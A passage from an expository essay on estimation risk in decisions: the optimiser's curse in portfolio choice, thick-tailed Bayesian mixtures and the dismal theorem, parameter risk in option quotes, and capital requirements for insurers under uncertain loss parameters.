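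Adding a safety margin to each estimate doesn't fix this. If all options have the same standard error, they all get the same margin and the ranking doesn't change. The margin also doesn't make the chosen option's estimate reliable for budgeting. An outer VaR at 90 per cent is too low one time in ten for an option fixed in advance, but for the best-looking of 30 equally good options it is too low with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. The large-sample guarantee for stock orders doesn't cover this case because it relied on there being a single best order.

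A portfolio makes the curse worse, because the investor chooses how much of each fund to buy and buys more of those whose returns are overestimated. Kan and Zhou (2005) show in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty* that if the covariances are known and the investor estimates the means of N assets from T periods, the plug-in portfolio costs N/(2ηT) more on average than the best portfolio, whatever the true means are. Its forecast cost is lower than the best portfolio's true cost by the same amount on average. For example, with ten independent funds that all have a true excess return of zero, 20 years of data and η = 3, the average forecast is a gain of 8.3 per cent of wealth a year, while the average true cost is 8.3 per cent.

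The mixture under a flat prior scales every holding down by 1/1.05, which lowers the true cost only to 7.6 per cent. A flat prior treats the funds as unrelated and allows any mean return, even 50 per cent a year, so it gives no reason to suspect a high estimate. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a prior that connects the options. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, notes that both their paper and one on multilevel decision trees a year later use this kind of hierarchical model, in which the options' true values come from a common distribution, and judges theirs the better paper.

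Suppose that the funds' true means are scattered around 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.0004. A 20-year estimate has an error variance of 0.002, so it gets a weight of 0.0004/0.0024, or one-sixth. A fund with an estimated excess return of 12 per cent therefore has a posterior mean of 7 per cent. If the prior is right, the investor doesn't need to correct this figure further when the fund was picked for having the highest estimate, because the posterior mean is correct on average whichever fund the data lead the investor to choose.

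### Tests on simulated returns

In 1976 Roger Klein and Vijay Bawa, and separately Stephen Brown, worked out the Bayesian portfolio for a flat prior when both means and covariances are unknown. As Kan and Zhou recount, it has the same formula as the plug-in portfolio, but with the mean and covariance of the mixture in place of the estimates. The effect is to multiply each standard plug-in holding by (T − N − 2)/(T + 1). With N = 25 assets and T = 60 months of data, the Bayesian investor holds 54 per cent as much of each asset as the plug-in investor.

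Much of that reduction corrects the bias from inverting an estimated covariance matrix, which exaggerates the holdings by an average factor of T/(T − N − 2), or 1.8 in the same case. Errors in the means and covariances together also cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. With 10 assets, 60 months and a best attainable Sharpe ratio (mean excess return divided by volatility) of 0.2 a month, the loss from errors in the means alone is 417 per cent of the gain available to someone who knows the parameters. The loss is 43 per cent from errors in the covariances alone and 847 per cent from both together.

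Brown's simulations suggested that the Bayesian portfolio does better than the plug-in one. Kan and Zhou prove that it does better on average, whatever the true means and covariances, provided T exceeds N + 4. In the stock problem at the ordinary shortage cost, the plug-in choice did better because the flat prior made orders too large. Here the flat prior makes holdings smaller, which helps because the plug-in holdings are too large.

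The plug-in rule is easy to beat, however. Kan and Zhou simulate normal monthly returns whose true means and covariances match 10 portfolios of New York shares sorted by company size, and then 25 portfolios sorted by size and book-to-market ratio. The table converts their results for η = 3 into costs, in per cent of wealth a month. The riskless account scores zero.

| Rule | 10 assets, 60 months | 10 assets, 120 months | 10 assets, 480 months | 25 assets, 120 months | 25 assets, 240 months |
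|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters known | −0.419 | −0.419 | −0.419 | −1.977 | −1.977 |
| Plug-in | 5.122 | 1.531 | −0.034 | 6.537 | 0.837 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 2.996 | 1.130 | −0.055 | 2.955 | 0.197 |
| Worst case over a confidence set | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.040 | −0.071 | −0.320 |
| Bayes–Stein | 0.899 | 0.220 | −0.203 | 0.201 | −0.829 |
| Three-fund | 0.343 | 0.053 | −0.206 | −0.600 | −1.002 |

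With 10 assets, the flat-prior investor still does worse than the riskless account after 30 years of data. The worst-case rule, which Lorenzo Garlappi, Raman Uppal and Tan Wang proposed, avoids large losses with 60 months of data by buying almost none of the risky assets. But it stays too cautious as data accumulate, capturing only a tenth of the available gain after 40 years. Kan and Zhou point out that its designers had a different objective, the welfare of an investor who dislikes uncertainty for its own sake.

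The two most successful rules pull the estimated means towards a common value. Philippe Jorion's Bayes–Stein rule does this with a prior. Kan and Zhou's three-fund rule adds the estimated minimum-variance portfolio, which requires no estimates of the means, to the plug-in portfolio and the riskless account. They show that this amounts to shrinking the means. For their 10 assets, the ideal weight on the common mean is 83 per cent after 10 years of data and 55 per cent after 40. The investor has to estimate that weight, which is why even the three-fund rule loses money with 10 years of data on 10 assets.

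### Tests on market data

An equally weighted portfolio requires no estimates. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared it with 14 other rules, including Bayesian ones, on seven datasets. None of the 14 consistently beat it on Sharpe ratio, risk-adjusted return or turnover. They also calculated that, with returns like those of US shares, the plug-in rule and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets. Equal weights are a harder benchmark to beat than the riskless account, which Kan and Zhou used.

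Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the exercise in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, using six updated datasets ending in 2023. Each month they estimated the parameters from the previous 120 months, formed each portfolio, held it for a month and deducted trading costs of 0.5 per cent of turnover. The table gives some of the monthly Sharpe ratios, where higher is better. The hindsight row uses the plug-in formula with estimates from the same returns used to evaluate it.

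| Rule | US sectors | US industries | Countries | Market and two factors | 20 share portfolios and market | The same, plus three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Plug-in, with hindsight | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Plug-in | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Bayes–Stein | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
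| Three-fund | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The drop from 0.55 to 0.06 for the industry portfolios is an example of the optimiser's curse in real data, and shrinkage recovers very little of the loss. The estimated rules beat equal weights on the last two datasets, but these contain portfolios sorted by characteristics that researchers had chosen partly because they had been associated with high returns in the past. Gelmini and Uberti find more rules that beat equal weights in at least one case than the original study did, but none that does so on every dataset and measure. They attribute the larger number to more volatile markets.

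Sharpe ratios make the plug-in rule look better than it is because they don't depend on the size of the investor's holdings. On the last dataset, the rule has more than twice the Sharpe ratio of equal weights, but its risk-adjusted gain, with η = 1, is 0.34 per cent a month, against 0.80 per cent for equal weights. On the industry data, extreme holdings give it an average risk-adjusted loss of 142 per cent of wealth a month.

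More recently, Kato, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Portfolio Optimization by Predictive Synthesis*, try to improve the predictive distribution itself by combining forecasts from several models, with weights that drift over time. They then choose portfolios by mean-variance, CVaR-type and risk-parity criteria, and test the method on 10 US and 10 Japanese shares from 2011 to 2019. The design makes it hard to draw conclusions about estimation risk. It assumes no trading costs, and the US list includes Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which few investors in 2011 could have known to choose. A ban on short selling also limits the damage from bad estimates.

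### When the variance is unknown too

If the investor in the single fund also has to estimate the volatility from the same 20 returns, the mixture under the usual flat prior becomes a Student distribution, which looks like a normal distribution in the middle but has thicker tails. *Bayesian Quantile-Based Portfolio Selection* (Bodnar, Lindholm and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form, which has n − k degrees of freedom for a portfolio of k assets and n observations. The fewer the degrees of freedom, the thicker the tails. The fund's return has 19 degrees of freedom, a centre of 0.06 and a scale of 0.2 × √1.05 = 0.205.

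This small change makes entropic risk infinite, as in the stock problem, but the thick posterior tail is now in the variance instead of mean demand. For large x, the density of a loss of x falls only like x⁻²⁰, too slowly to offset the growth of exp(ηwx) for any positive w and η, regardless of how many years of data there are. A short position has the same problem in the other tail. Only w = 0 has finite risk, so the investor should hold none of the fund, even if it has beaten the account in every year of the data.

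A mean-variance investor who uses the same Student distribution has no difficulty, because its variance is finite, at 0.047. The best share is 0.43. Mean-variance and entropic risk agree for normal returns but give different results for this Student distribution.

For a shareholder who buys without borrowing, however, the infinite entropic risk is an artefact of including losses larger than the stake, which such a shareholder cannot suffer. At a share of 0.50, the product of the density and the exponential starts to rise only when the loss exceeds about 13 times the stake. If losses are capped at 100 per cent of the stake, entropic risk is finite and the best share is about 0.42. Raising the cap to ten times the stake makes no visible difference.

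CVaR needs no cap because it is finite whenever the mean is, which here requires at least three years of data. Under the Student mixture, CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of cases is 39.7 per cent of the amount invested. But CVaR doubles when the stake doubles, so minimising it alone leads to a holding of either zero or as much as possible. The investor has to combine it with something else, such as a limit on CVaR. If CVaR may not exceed 20 per cent of wealth, the largest permitted share is 0.57 under the plug-in model and 0.50 under the Student mixture. With the same estimates from only five years of data, the largest share under the mixture is 0.31.

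Bodnar and colleagues find that when an investor has no riskless account, a portfolio with the lowest VaR or CVaR may not exist if the confidence level is too low. This is because the investor can keep lowering the measure by buying more of the assets with high estimated returns and selling the others short. When such a portfolio does exist, they find that the Bayesian version outperforms the plug-in version, particularly at predicting VaR on new data.

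### The dismal theorem

The same integral caused a dispute about climate policy. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to people whose consumption is C, so that it matters far more to those who have lost nearly everything. The value today of one more sure unit in the future is then proportional to

E[C^(−η)] = E[exp(−η log C)].

This is the expectation inside entropic risk, with log C in place of the fund's return. If log C is normal but its variance is uncertain, the mixture is again a Student distribution and the expectation is infinite.

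Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used this arithmetic for what became known as the dismal theorem. He argues that prior knowledge does not bound the damage from warming narrowly enough, and that Bayesian learning from limited data still leaves thick tails. The effect of these tails can outweigh that of discounting, which dominates most economic analyses of climate policy. Discounting at 4 per cent a year for two centuries divides a finite future benefit by about 3,000 but leaves an infinite one infinite.

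A floor under consumption makes the value finite, but the value then depends on the floor. Suppose η is 2 and log C, measured from its expected level, has a Student distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.25. If consumption cannot fall below a hundredth of its expected level, a sure extra unit is worth 1.8 times what it would be without uncertainty. With a floor of a thousandth, it is worth 8.9 times as much, and with a floor of a ten-thousandth, about 210 times. The chance that consumption would fall to the highest of these floors is only about 1 in 39,000. With a normal distribution of the same scale, the extra unit is worth 1.13 times as much, and the choice of floor has practically no effect.

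William Nordhaus, whose models of climate and the economy rely on standard cost-benefit analysis, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009). He agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distributions, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. The formula above shows two of them. The tail of log C must be thick, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expectation can be finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can apply.

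That objection to the infinity is sound, but it does less to answer the underlying worry. Weitzman (2011) later wrote of being far more committed to the basic ideas about thick-tailed uncertainty than to the technicalities. The shareholder's cap comes from the legal limit on what a share can lose, and the best holding is almost the same for any reasonable cap. Nothing comparable fixes the floor for a civilisation, and the example shows how much can depend on that floor. Using the CVaR of lost consumption would also give a finite answer, because nobody can lose more than all their consumption, but it would treat losing 99 per cent of consumption as almost the same as losing all of it. Whether they are almost the same is a large part of the disagreement between Weitzman and Nordhaus.

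## Quoting an option price from a calibrated model

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. The market sets the prices of options on large share indices, which trade all day. But if a client wants an option with an unusual date or payoff that nobody trades, a dealer has to price it with a model. Cont (2006), in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*, mentions that in 1997 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced a loss of $83 million on mispriced interest-rate derivatives, and NatWest announced a loss of £50 million.

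In an option pricing model, the price of an option is its average payoff under probabilities that reflect market prices, not forecasts. In the best-known example, the Black–Scholes model, the share's volatility is the only input the dealer can't look up. Dealers therefore often calibrate the model by searching for parameter values that reproduce the prices of options that do trade. More than one set of values may fit those prices.

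### Three fits to one quote

A share trades at 100, the interest rate is zero, and the only traded option on the share is a one-year call with a strike of 100. The call's bid is 7.87 and its ask is 8.07, so the midpoint is 7.97. A client asks for a six-month call with a strike of 120. The dealer uses Black–Scholes but lets volatility differ between the two halves of the year. The price of the one-year call then depends only on the average variance over the year, while the price of the six-month call depends only on volatility in the first half.

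| Volatility | First half | Second half | One-year call | Six-month call, strike 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20% | 20% | 7.97 | 0.72 |
| Rising | 15% | 24.4% | 8.07 | 0.20 |
| Falling | 25% | 14% | 8.07 | 1.52 |

All three settings fit the quote to within the market's spread. Flat volatility fits best, so the plug-in price is 0.72. But the call is worth more than seven times as much under falling volatility as under rising volatility.

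A quote for any six-month call would largely settle the matter, but a longer record of share prices might not. Cont points out that if the share price can jump, or its volatility varies randomly, even knowing exactly how the share behaves isn't enough to determine the probabilities to use for pricing.

### Cont's range

Cont measures model uncertainty by the gap between the highest and lowest prices across a set of calibrated models:

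μ(X) = max E_Q[X] − min E_Q[X],

where X is the option's payoff and each model Q reproduces the market prices of the traded options, at least to within their spreads. For an option that already trades, the gap is no wider than the market's spread. The same limit applies, in effect, to any payoff that the dealer can assemble from traded options, because the cost of assembling it doesn't depend on a model.

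For the six-month call, the three settings give a range of 0.20 to 1.52. If the dealer allows every split of volatility that matches 7.97 exactly, the range widens to between 0 and 2.15, so the range depends heavily on which models the dealer considers.

In an example, Cont compares a model in which the share price jumps with one in which it moves continuously, with a volatility that depends on the date and the share price. Cont fits the continuous model to option prices generated by the jump model, and both give a price of 3.54 for an at-the-money call. But for a knock-out call, which becomes worthless if the share price reaches 110, the continuous model gives 2.73 and the jump model 1.63, a difference of 40 per cent of the higher price.

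Exact calibration can be difficult for complex models, so Cont also proposes a version that allows models that fit poorly but penalises them. Each model's price is adjusted by its error on the traded options. The upper price is the highest price minus error across the models, and the lower price is the lowest price plus error. If the models with rising and falling volatility each have an error of 0.10, the range for the six-month call narrows to 0.30 to 1.42.

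Cont rejects averaging over models for two reasons. First, dealers have little experience assigning probabilities to models, such as a jump model versus one with random volatility. Second, averaging gives a prediction of the price, whereas a risk manager wants to know how wrong the price could be. The second objection applies only to taking the mean, so a dealer who does have a distribution over models can apply a different functional to it.

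### From a distribution to two quotes

Bannör and Scherer (2013), in *Capturing parameter risk with convex risk measures*, take this route, extending Cont's work and that of Lindström (2010), in *Implications of parameter uncertainty on option prices*. A survey by the same pair, Bannör and Scherer (2014), *Model Risk and Uncertainty*, sets out the method:

1. Put a probability distribution on the parameter θ.
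2. Compute the option's price E_θ[X] for each θ.
3. Apply a convex risk functional ρ, such as CVaR, to the distribution of these prices. The result, ρ(E_θ[X]), is the ask, the price at which the dealer sells.
4. Do the same for the negated payoff and reverse the sign. The result, −ρ(−E_θ[X]), is the bid, the price at which the dealer buys.

The dealer applies the outer objective to the model price instead of the expected cost, and uses it to set the bid and ask rather than to choose an action. The ask is the payment that makes the seller's risk zero. If the parameters θ were known, the bid and ask would be equal, so the spread covers only parameter risk.

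The distribution in the first step can come from two places. One is the sampling distribution of the estimator, which a dealer can use when estimating volatility from past returns. With normal returns, the estimated variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. For 60 returns and an estimated volatility of 20 per cent, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. Bannör and Scherer show that with CVaR or entropic risk, the quotes converge to the true price as the estimator converges to the true θ, provided the price is a bounded and continuous function of θ.

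Calibration has no sampling distribution, so Bannör and Scherer construct one from the fitting errors. Let ε(θ) be the typical error on the traded options and ε* the smallest error that any θ achieves. One of their choices gives θ a weight proportional to

exp(−((ε(θ) − ε*)/λ)²),

where λ sets how quickly the weight falls as the fit gets worse. With λ = 0.12, an error of 0.10 gets half the weight of a perfect fit. The weights are then a half for flat volatility and a quarter each for rising and falling.

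| Rule for the six-month call | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Cont's range | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Cont's range with penalty | 0.30 | 1.42 |

The average is above the plug-in price because the value of this call rises more than proportionally with volatility. For the ask, the worst half consists of falling volatility and half of the weight on flat volatility, which gives (1.52 + 0.72)/2 = 1.12. CVaR over the worst quarter uses only the highest-priced setting when selling and the lowest-priced when buying, so it reproduces Cont's range.

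### What the weights mean

A weight based on fitting error resembles a posterior probability, and in the simplest case it is one. Suppose each quoted price equals the true model's price plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.085. With a flat prior over the three settings, a single quote and a best fit with zero error, Bayes' rule gives the same weights as λ = 0.12.

Suppose there are four quotes, and the settings with rising and falling volatility miss each one by 0.10. Each miss halves the likelihood of those settings relative to the best fit, leaving it at 6 per cent. The average error is still 0.10, so the calibration weight stays at a half. The CVaR quotes over the worst half would narrow to 0.66 and 0.81 under Bayes' rule, but would stay at 0.46 and 1.12 under Bannör and Scherer's construction.

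Bayes' rule is right here if the errors are independent noise. Often they aren't, because a model of the wrong shape will misprice neighbouring options in the same direction, and four such errors provide less evidence than four independent ones. The calibration weights avoid the overconfidence that comes from treating these errors as independent, but only because the weights don't depend on the amount of evidence. Their spread depends on λ instead, so halving λ to 0.06 narrows the quotes to 0.66 and 0.81 without any new data.

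The ask also depends on which parameter values the dealer lists. If the dealer adds a second setting almost identical to falling volatility, the combined weight on falling volatility rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and the ask over the worst half rises from 1.12 to 1.36. A fine grid causes the same problem less visibly, because equal steps in volatility are unequal steps in variance. The grid is in effect a prior, so it would be better to choose it as one.

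The dealer also has to choose how to measure the model's error against the market. Guillaume and Schoutens (2015), in *Bid-Ask Spread for Exotic Options under Conic Finance*, point out that both Cont's range and Bannör and Scherer's weights depend on this choice. Errors can be measured in prices or in implied volatilities, and they can be squared, absolute or relative. The choice affects which parameter values fit best.

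### How wide the quotes are

Bannör and Scherer use their quotes to compare three models on several exotic options (options with non-standard payoffs). In the Heston model volatility varies randomly, in the Barndorff-Nielsen–Shephard model it jumps, and in the Variance Gamma model the share price moves by jumps. The model with the widest spread for a given option has the most parameter risk for that option.

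Guillaume and Schoutens calibrated the Variance Gamma model to S&P 500 options on each trading day from October 2008 to October 2009, using 26 reasonable procedures. They kept the calibrations that priced at least a given share of the traded options within the market's bid-ask spread, then found the range of prices these calibrations gave for several three-month options. The table gives the average range as a percentage of the mid-price.

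| Option | Payoff depends on | At least 50% within spread | At least 75% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | final index level | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Down-and-in put | whether the index falls to a barrier | 7.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Lookback call | lowest level reached | 17.9 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| Asian call | average level | 29.8 | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| Up-and-in call | whether the index rises by 25% | 43.8 | 22.1 | 10.3 |

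The ordinary call is close to the options used for calibration, so the procedures give similar prices for it. The other payoffs depend on the path of the index, which the traded options constrain less. The ranges narrow from left to right partly because a stricter filter leaves fewer calibrations.

In *Practice-relevant model validation* (2022), Cummins, Gogolin and colleagues found far less parameter risk in a contract to store natural gas for a year. They applied Bannör and Scherer's weights to a one-factor Variance Gamma model of gas prices. Bannör and Scherer had discarded parameter sets with an error more than 2 per cent above the smallest, but Cummins and colleagues raised the cut-off to 3 per cent because gas options trade less. They kept 807 of 2,548 sets. The contract's value had a standard deviation of only 0.38 per cent of its mean.

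That figure covers only a small region around the best fit, since two of the three parameters varied by no more than 10 per cent either way. The third, the speed at which gas prices return to normal, varied by up to 30 per cent. It had the most influence on the contract's value but little on the fit, and that combination should worry a dealer most. Cummins and colleagues also set λ equal to the variance of the errors. Variance is in squared units, so expressing the errors as percentages instead of fractions would change the weights.

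Cummins and colleagues had to estimate some parameters of a two-factor model from past prices because too few of the relevant options traded. They multiplied the calibration weight by the sampling density of the estimated parameters, which combined Bannör and Scherer's two sources in one distribution.

These spreads all assume that the family of models is correct. The slides for *Calibration Risk for Exotic Options in the Heston model* summarise an earlier comparison in which prices varied between models by 15 per cent for lookback options, 40 per cent for cliquets (which pay a sum of capped returns) and 200 per cent for barrier options. *Model risk quantification in option pricing* (Montag and Persson, 2015) extends the weighting to several families using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

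Checking the model prices requires exotic options that trade. In *Performance of advanced stock price models when it becomes exotic*, Schoutens and Stier (2021) calibrated several models to ordinary options on the German DAX index and compared the models' prices for barrier options with market prices. The Bates model, which adds jumps to Heston's random volatility, did very well. Prices from the Heston model and a continuous model like Cont's were 5 to 6 per cent too low, and those from the Barndorff-Nielsen–Shephard model were too high. A dealer who used only the Heston model would have centred the quotes too low, however carefully they had weighted its parameters.

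Valuing a power plant raises the same problem, because the right to run it only when electricity is expensive enough is an option. Bannör, Kiesel and colleagues (2016), in *Parametric model risk and power plant valuation*, apply the method to fossil-fuel plants, and their working paper identifies price spikes as by far the largest source of model risk. Harms and Kiesel (2019), in *Structural Electricity Models and Asymptotically Normal Estimators to Quantify Parameter Risk*, also take the CVaR of a plant's value over the estimated parameters, but they derive the confidence level from options that are far in the money. This ties the level to the market, unlike an arbitrary choice such as the worst half.

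### Hedging parameter risk

Dealers normally hedge an option by trading the share, but the size of the hedge comes from a model too. Cont simulates the standard Black–Scholes hedge for a one-year call on a share whose price sometimes jumps, and reports that the profit or loss can reach 20 per cent of the option's value. Applying the range μ to the hedged position instead of to the option alone measures this remaining exposure.

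Other options can offset the parameter risk. Suppose the dealer has already sold three forward-start calls, which in six months will become six-month calls with a strike equal to the share price then. Each is worth 5.64 if volatility is flat, 6.87 if it is rising and 3.95 if it is falling, so they are worth most when the 120 call is worth least. Selling ten of the 120 calls as well raises the CVaR of the whole position over the worst half from 18.77 to 25.56, or by 0.68 per call. The dealer can therefore charge 0.68, less than the plug-in price, for a call that would need an ask of 1.12 on its own. Dealers offer better prices for options that suit their existing positions, and Bannör and Scherer give this as a reason to require convexity.

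In *Hedging parameter risk*, Claußen, Rösch and Schmelzle (2019) study estimated parameters that enter a risk measure instead of a price. They develop a general framework for hedging the resulting error and apply it to credit portfolios, where they stress the importance of the estimation method and diversification. Claußen (2015) had earlier found, in *Essays on Risk Management of Financial Institutions*, that parameter errors in credit models can distort CVaR more than VaR, and that a higher confidence level worsens the distortion.

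## Setting the capital of a bank or an insurer

A bank or an insurer holds capital so that it can still pay what it owes after a very bad year. Regulators set the minimum with a tail measure. Under Solvency II, the European regime for insurers, the probability that losses exceed capital within a year must be at most 0.5 per cent, so the requirement is a VaR. International rules on banks' market risk use CVaR, which they call expected shortfall. Both measures require the firm to estimate a part of the loss distribution where it has seen few or no losses.

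### How often plug-in capital fails

Suppose an insurer has ten years of records, and its yearly losses follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. The 99th percentile of an exponential distribution is ln 100 ≈ 4.605 times its mean, so the plug-in rule sets capital at 4.605 times the average recorded loss. In *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Gerrard and Tsanakas (2011) ask how often such capital is too small. They treat the capital as random, since another ten years would have given a different average. Their failure probability is the share of insurers that a regulator would expect to fail next year if they all applied the same rule to their own records.

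Let S be the total of n recorded losses, kS the capital and Y next year's loss. Given S, the loss exceeds the capital with probability e^(−kS/m). This is a product of n independent factors e^(−kX/m), one for each recorded loss X, and each factor averages 1/(1 + k). The failure probability is therefore

P(Y > kS) = (1 + k)^(−n).

The plug-in rule has k = 0.4605, so the probability of failure is 1.4605⁻¹⁰, or 2.26 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Underestimating the average raises the probability of failure more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The probability is 4.0 per cent for an insurer whose estimate is 30 per cent too low and 0.25 per cent for one whose estimate is 30 per cent too high.

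The unknown mean drops out of the formula because doubling every loss also doubles the capital. Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that, with maximum-likelihood estimates, the unknown parameters drop out for every location-scale family. The members of such a family, such as the normal, differ only by a shift and a change of scale. The result also covers any family that an increasing transformation turns into a location-scale one. For instance, the logarithm of a lognormal loss is normal, and the logarithm of a Pareto loss with a known minimum is exponential. The table gives failure probabilities in per cent for plug-in capital at the 99th percentile.

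| Loss family | 10 observations | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential or Pareto | 2.26 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Normal or lognormal | 3.23 | 1.97 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Weibull, maximum likelihood | 5.31 | 2.37 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| Weibull, probability-weighted moments | 3.06 | 1.99 | 1.39 | 1.20 |

The failure probability is the same for Pareto and exponential losses, even though the Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. The number of parameters and the estimation method matter more than the heaviness of the tail. The two Weibull rows differ only in estimation method. The relative error is larger when the target is stricter. With ten observations and a target of 0.1 per cent, plug-in capital fails 0.52 per cent of the time for exponential losses, 1.04 per cent for normal losses and 3.24 per cent for Weibull losses fitted by maximum likelihood.

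### Capital from the mixture

With the prior 1/m, next year's loss exceeds x with probability (S/(S + x))¹⁰ under the mixture, by the same calculation as in the stock problem. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives x = S(100^(1/10) − 1) = 0.5849S, or 5.849 times the average recorded loss. With k = 0.5849, the failure probability is 1.5849⁻¹⁰, or exactly 1 per cent. As with the stock orders, the Bayesian calculation holds the records fixed and averages over m, but the capital it gives also has the right failure rate when m is fixed and the records vary. Gerrard and Tsanakas show that this holds for every family covered by their first result if the prior is 1/σ, where σ is the scale parameter.

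Other priors do not give the target failure probability. A flat prior on m raises the capital to 6.68 times the average and lowers the failure probability to 0.60 per cent. The prior 1/m² lowers the capital to 5.20 times the average and raises the failure probability to 1.52 per cent.

A regulator could get the same result by keeping the plug-in rule and raising the percentile. For exponential losses and ten observations, the 99.71st percentile of the fitted distribution is again 5.849 times the average. But the right percentile depends on the loss family and the number of observations, so the regulator would have to know both for every portfolio and justify setting different percentiles. Gerrard and Tsanakas therefore prefer the mixture, because the regulator can set the same percentile for every firm and leave the calculation to the firms.

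Neither method ensures that a particular insurer has enough capital. Under the plug-in rule, 54 per cent of insurers with ten years of exponential losses hold less than the true 99th percentile. Under the mixture, 27 per cent still do, and the failure rate averages 1 per cent only because the others hold more than they need. That average suits a regulator responsible for the whole market, but is less reassuring to the customers of an insurer that happened to have low losses in its ten years.

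Insurers can also reduce the error by sharing data. If two insurers have the same m and ten years of records each, and both set plug-in capital from all 20 observations, each one's failure probability falls from 2.26 to 1.59 per cent. Their failures are no longer independent, because a low shared average leaves both short of capital. The chance that both fail therefore stays at 0.051 per cent, twice what it would be if the failures were still independent. Gerrard and Tsanakas find that when one insurer has more data than the other, and both aim for the same percentile, sharing also lowers the chance that both fail.

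### Residual estimation risk

A failure probability doesn't measure how much money is missing. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Parameter uncertainty and residual estimation risk*, express the problem in money. If K is the capital that a rule produces from random records, the residual estimation risk is

ρ(Y − K),

where ρ is the functional that the regulator uses and the calculation is under the true distribution. It is zero if K always equals ρ(Y). If it is positive, it is the fixed sum that would have to be added to K to make the position acceptable.

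The residual risk is 0.82m for the insurer with plug-in capital at the 99th percentile. The insurer can't add this amount to its capital because it doesn't know m. If it adds 0.82 times its average recorded loss instead, the failure probability falls only to 1.31 per cent, because the insurers with the least capital also add the least. Using the mixture adds 1.24 times the average recorded loss, and part of that addition compensates for this effect.

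Now suppose the regulator uses CVaR over the worst 1 per cent. For an exponential distribution this is 5.605 times the mean, one mean more than the percentile. The capital rules compare as follows for ten observations:

| Rule | Capital ÷ average recorded loss | Residual risk ÷ true mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 5.61 | 1.16 |
| Plug-in with one bootstrap correction | 6.76 | 0.44 |
| Plug-in with two bootstrap corrections | 7.20 | 0.18 |
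| Mixture | 7.61 | −0.05 |

A bootstrap correction estimates the residual risk as if the fitted distribution were the true one, and adds it to the capital. Repeating the step corrects the remaining error. The mixture sets slightly too much capital, and a multiple of 7.52 would bring the residual risk to zero.

Bignozzi and Tsanakas show that such a multiple always exists in location-scale families, because the residual risk of the plug-in rule does not depend on the location and is proportional to the scale. If only the location is unknown, capital from the mixture has exactly zero residual risk. If only the scale is unknown, as here, the exact result holds for the ratio of loss to capital: ρ(Y/K − 1) = 0. The mixture's 7.61 is exactly right by that measure, so the small overshoot in the table comes from measuring the shortfall as a difference.

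When both parameters of a normal loss distribution are unknown, capital set from the mixture is very nearly right. For CVaR over the worst 1 per cent, estimated from 20 losses, the residual risk of plug-in capital is 14.1 per cent of the amount by which the true requirement exceeds the mean loss. With 100 losses it is 3.0 per cent. The residual risk of capital from the mixture, measured the same way, is −0.5 per cent with 20 losses and −0.1 per cent with 100.

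Lognormal losses, which are common in insurance, cause a more serious difficulty. Under the mixture, the logarithm of the loss has a Student distribution, so the mean and CVaR of the loss are infinite, however many years of data the insurer has. The Pareto family has the same problem. Bignozzi and Tsanakas replace CVaR with the average loss between two high percentiles, the upper one being the 99.7th. This average is finite, and capital calculated from the mixture then has a residual risk close to zero, but the measure ignores the largest losses and is not coherent. An insurer whose policies cap its payments could instead include the cap in the model.

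All of these corrections assume that the losses follow the fitted family of distributions. Bignozzi and Tsanakas also apply their truncated measure when a normal distribution is fitted to losses that follow a Student distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. As the sample grows from 50 to 1,000 observations, the residual risk falls from 10.0 to 4.7 per cent with the normal fit, and from 5.4 to 0.4 per cent with a Student fit.

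An insurer can avoid choosing a family of distributions by estimating the percentile directly from its recorded losses, a method known as historical simulation. With 100 observations, the estimated 99th percentile is the second-largest loss. A new loss is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so it exceeds that estimate with probability 2/101, or 1.98 per cent, whatever the distribution. Even if the insurer sets its capital at the largest recorded loss, it needs at least 99 observations to keep the probability of a larger loss to 1 per cent. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Model uncertainty in risk capital measurement*, calculate the residual risk of historical simulation for lognormal losses with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. At the 99th percentile, it is 6.5 per cent of the true requirement with 100 observations and 1.7 per cent with 500. They find that Bayesian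 methods with several candidate families remove only part of the error from choosing the wrong model.

### Averaging before or after taking the tail

A firm with a posterior over models could also compute the CVaR under each model and average the results. This can give much less capital than taking the CVaR of the mixture.

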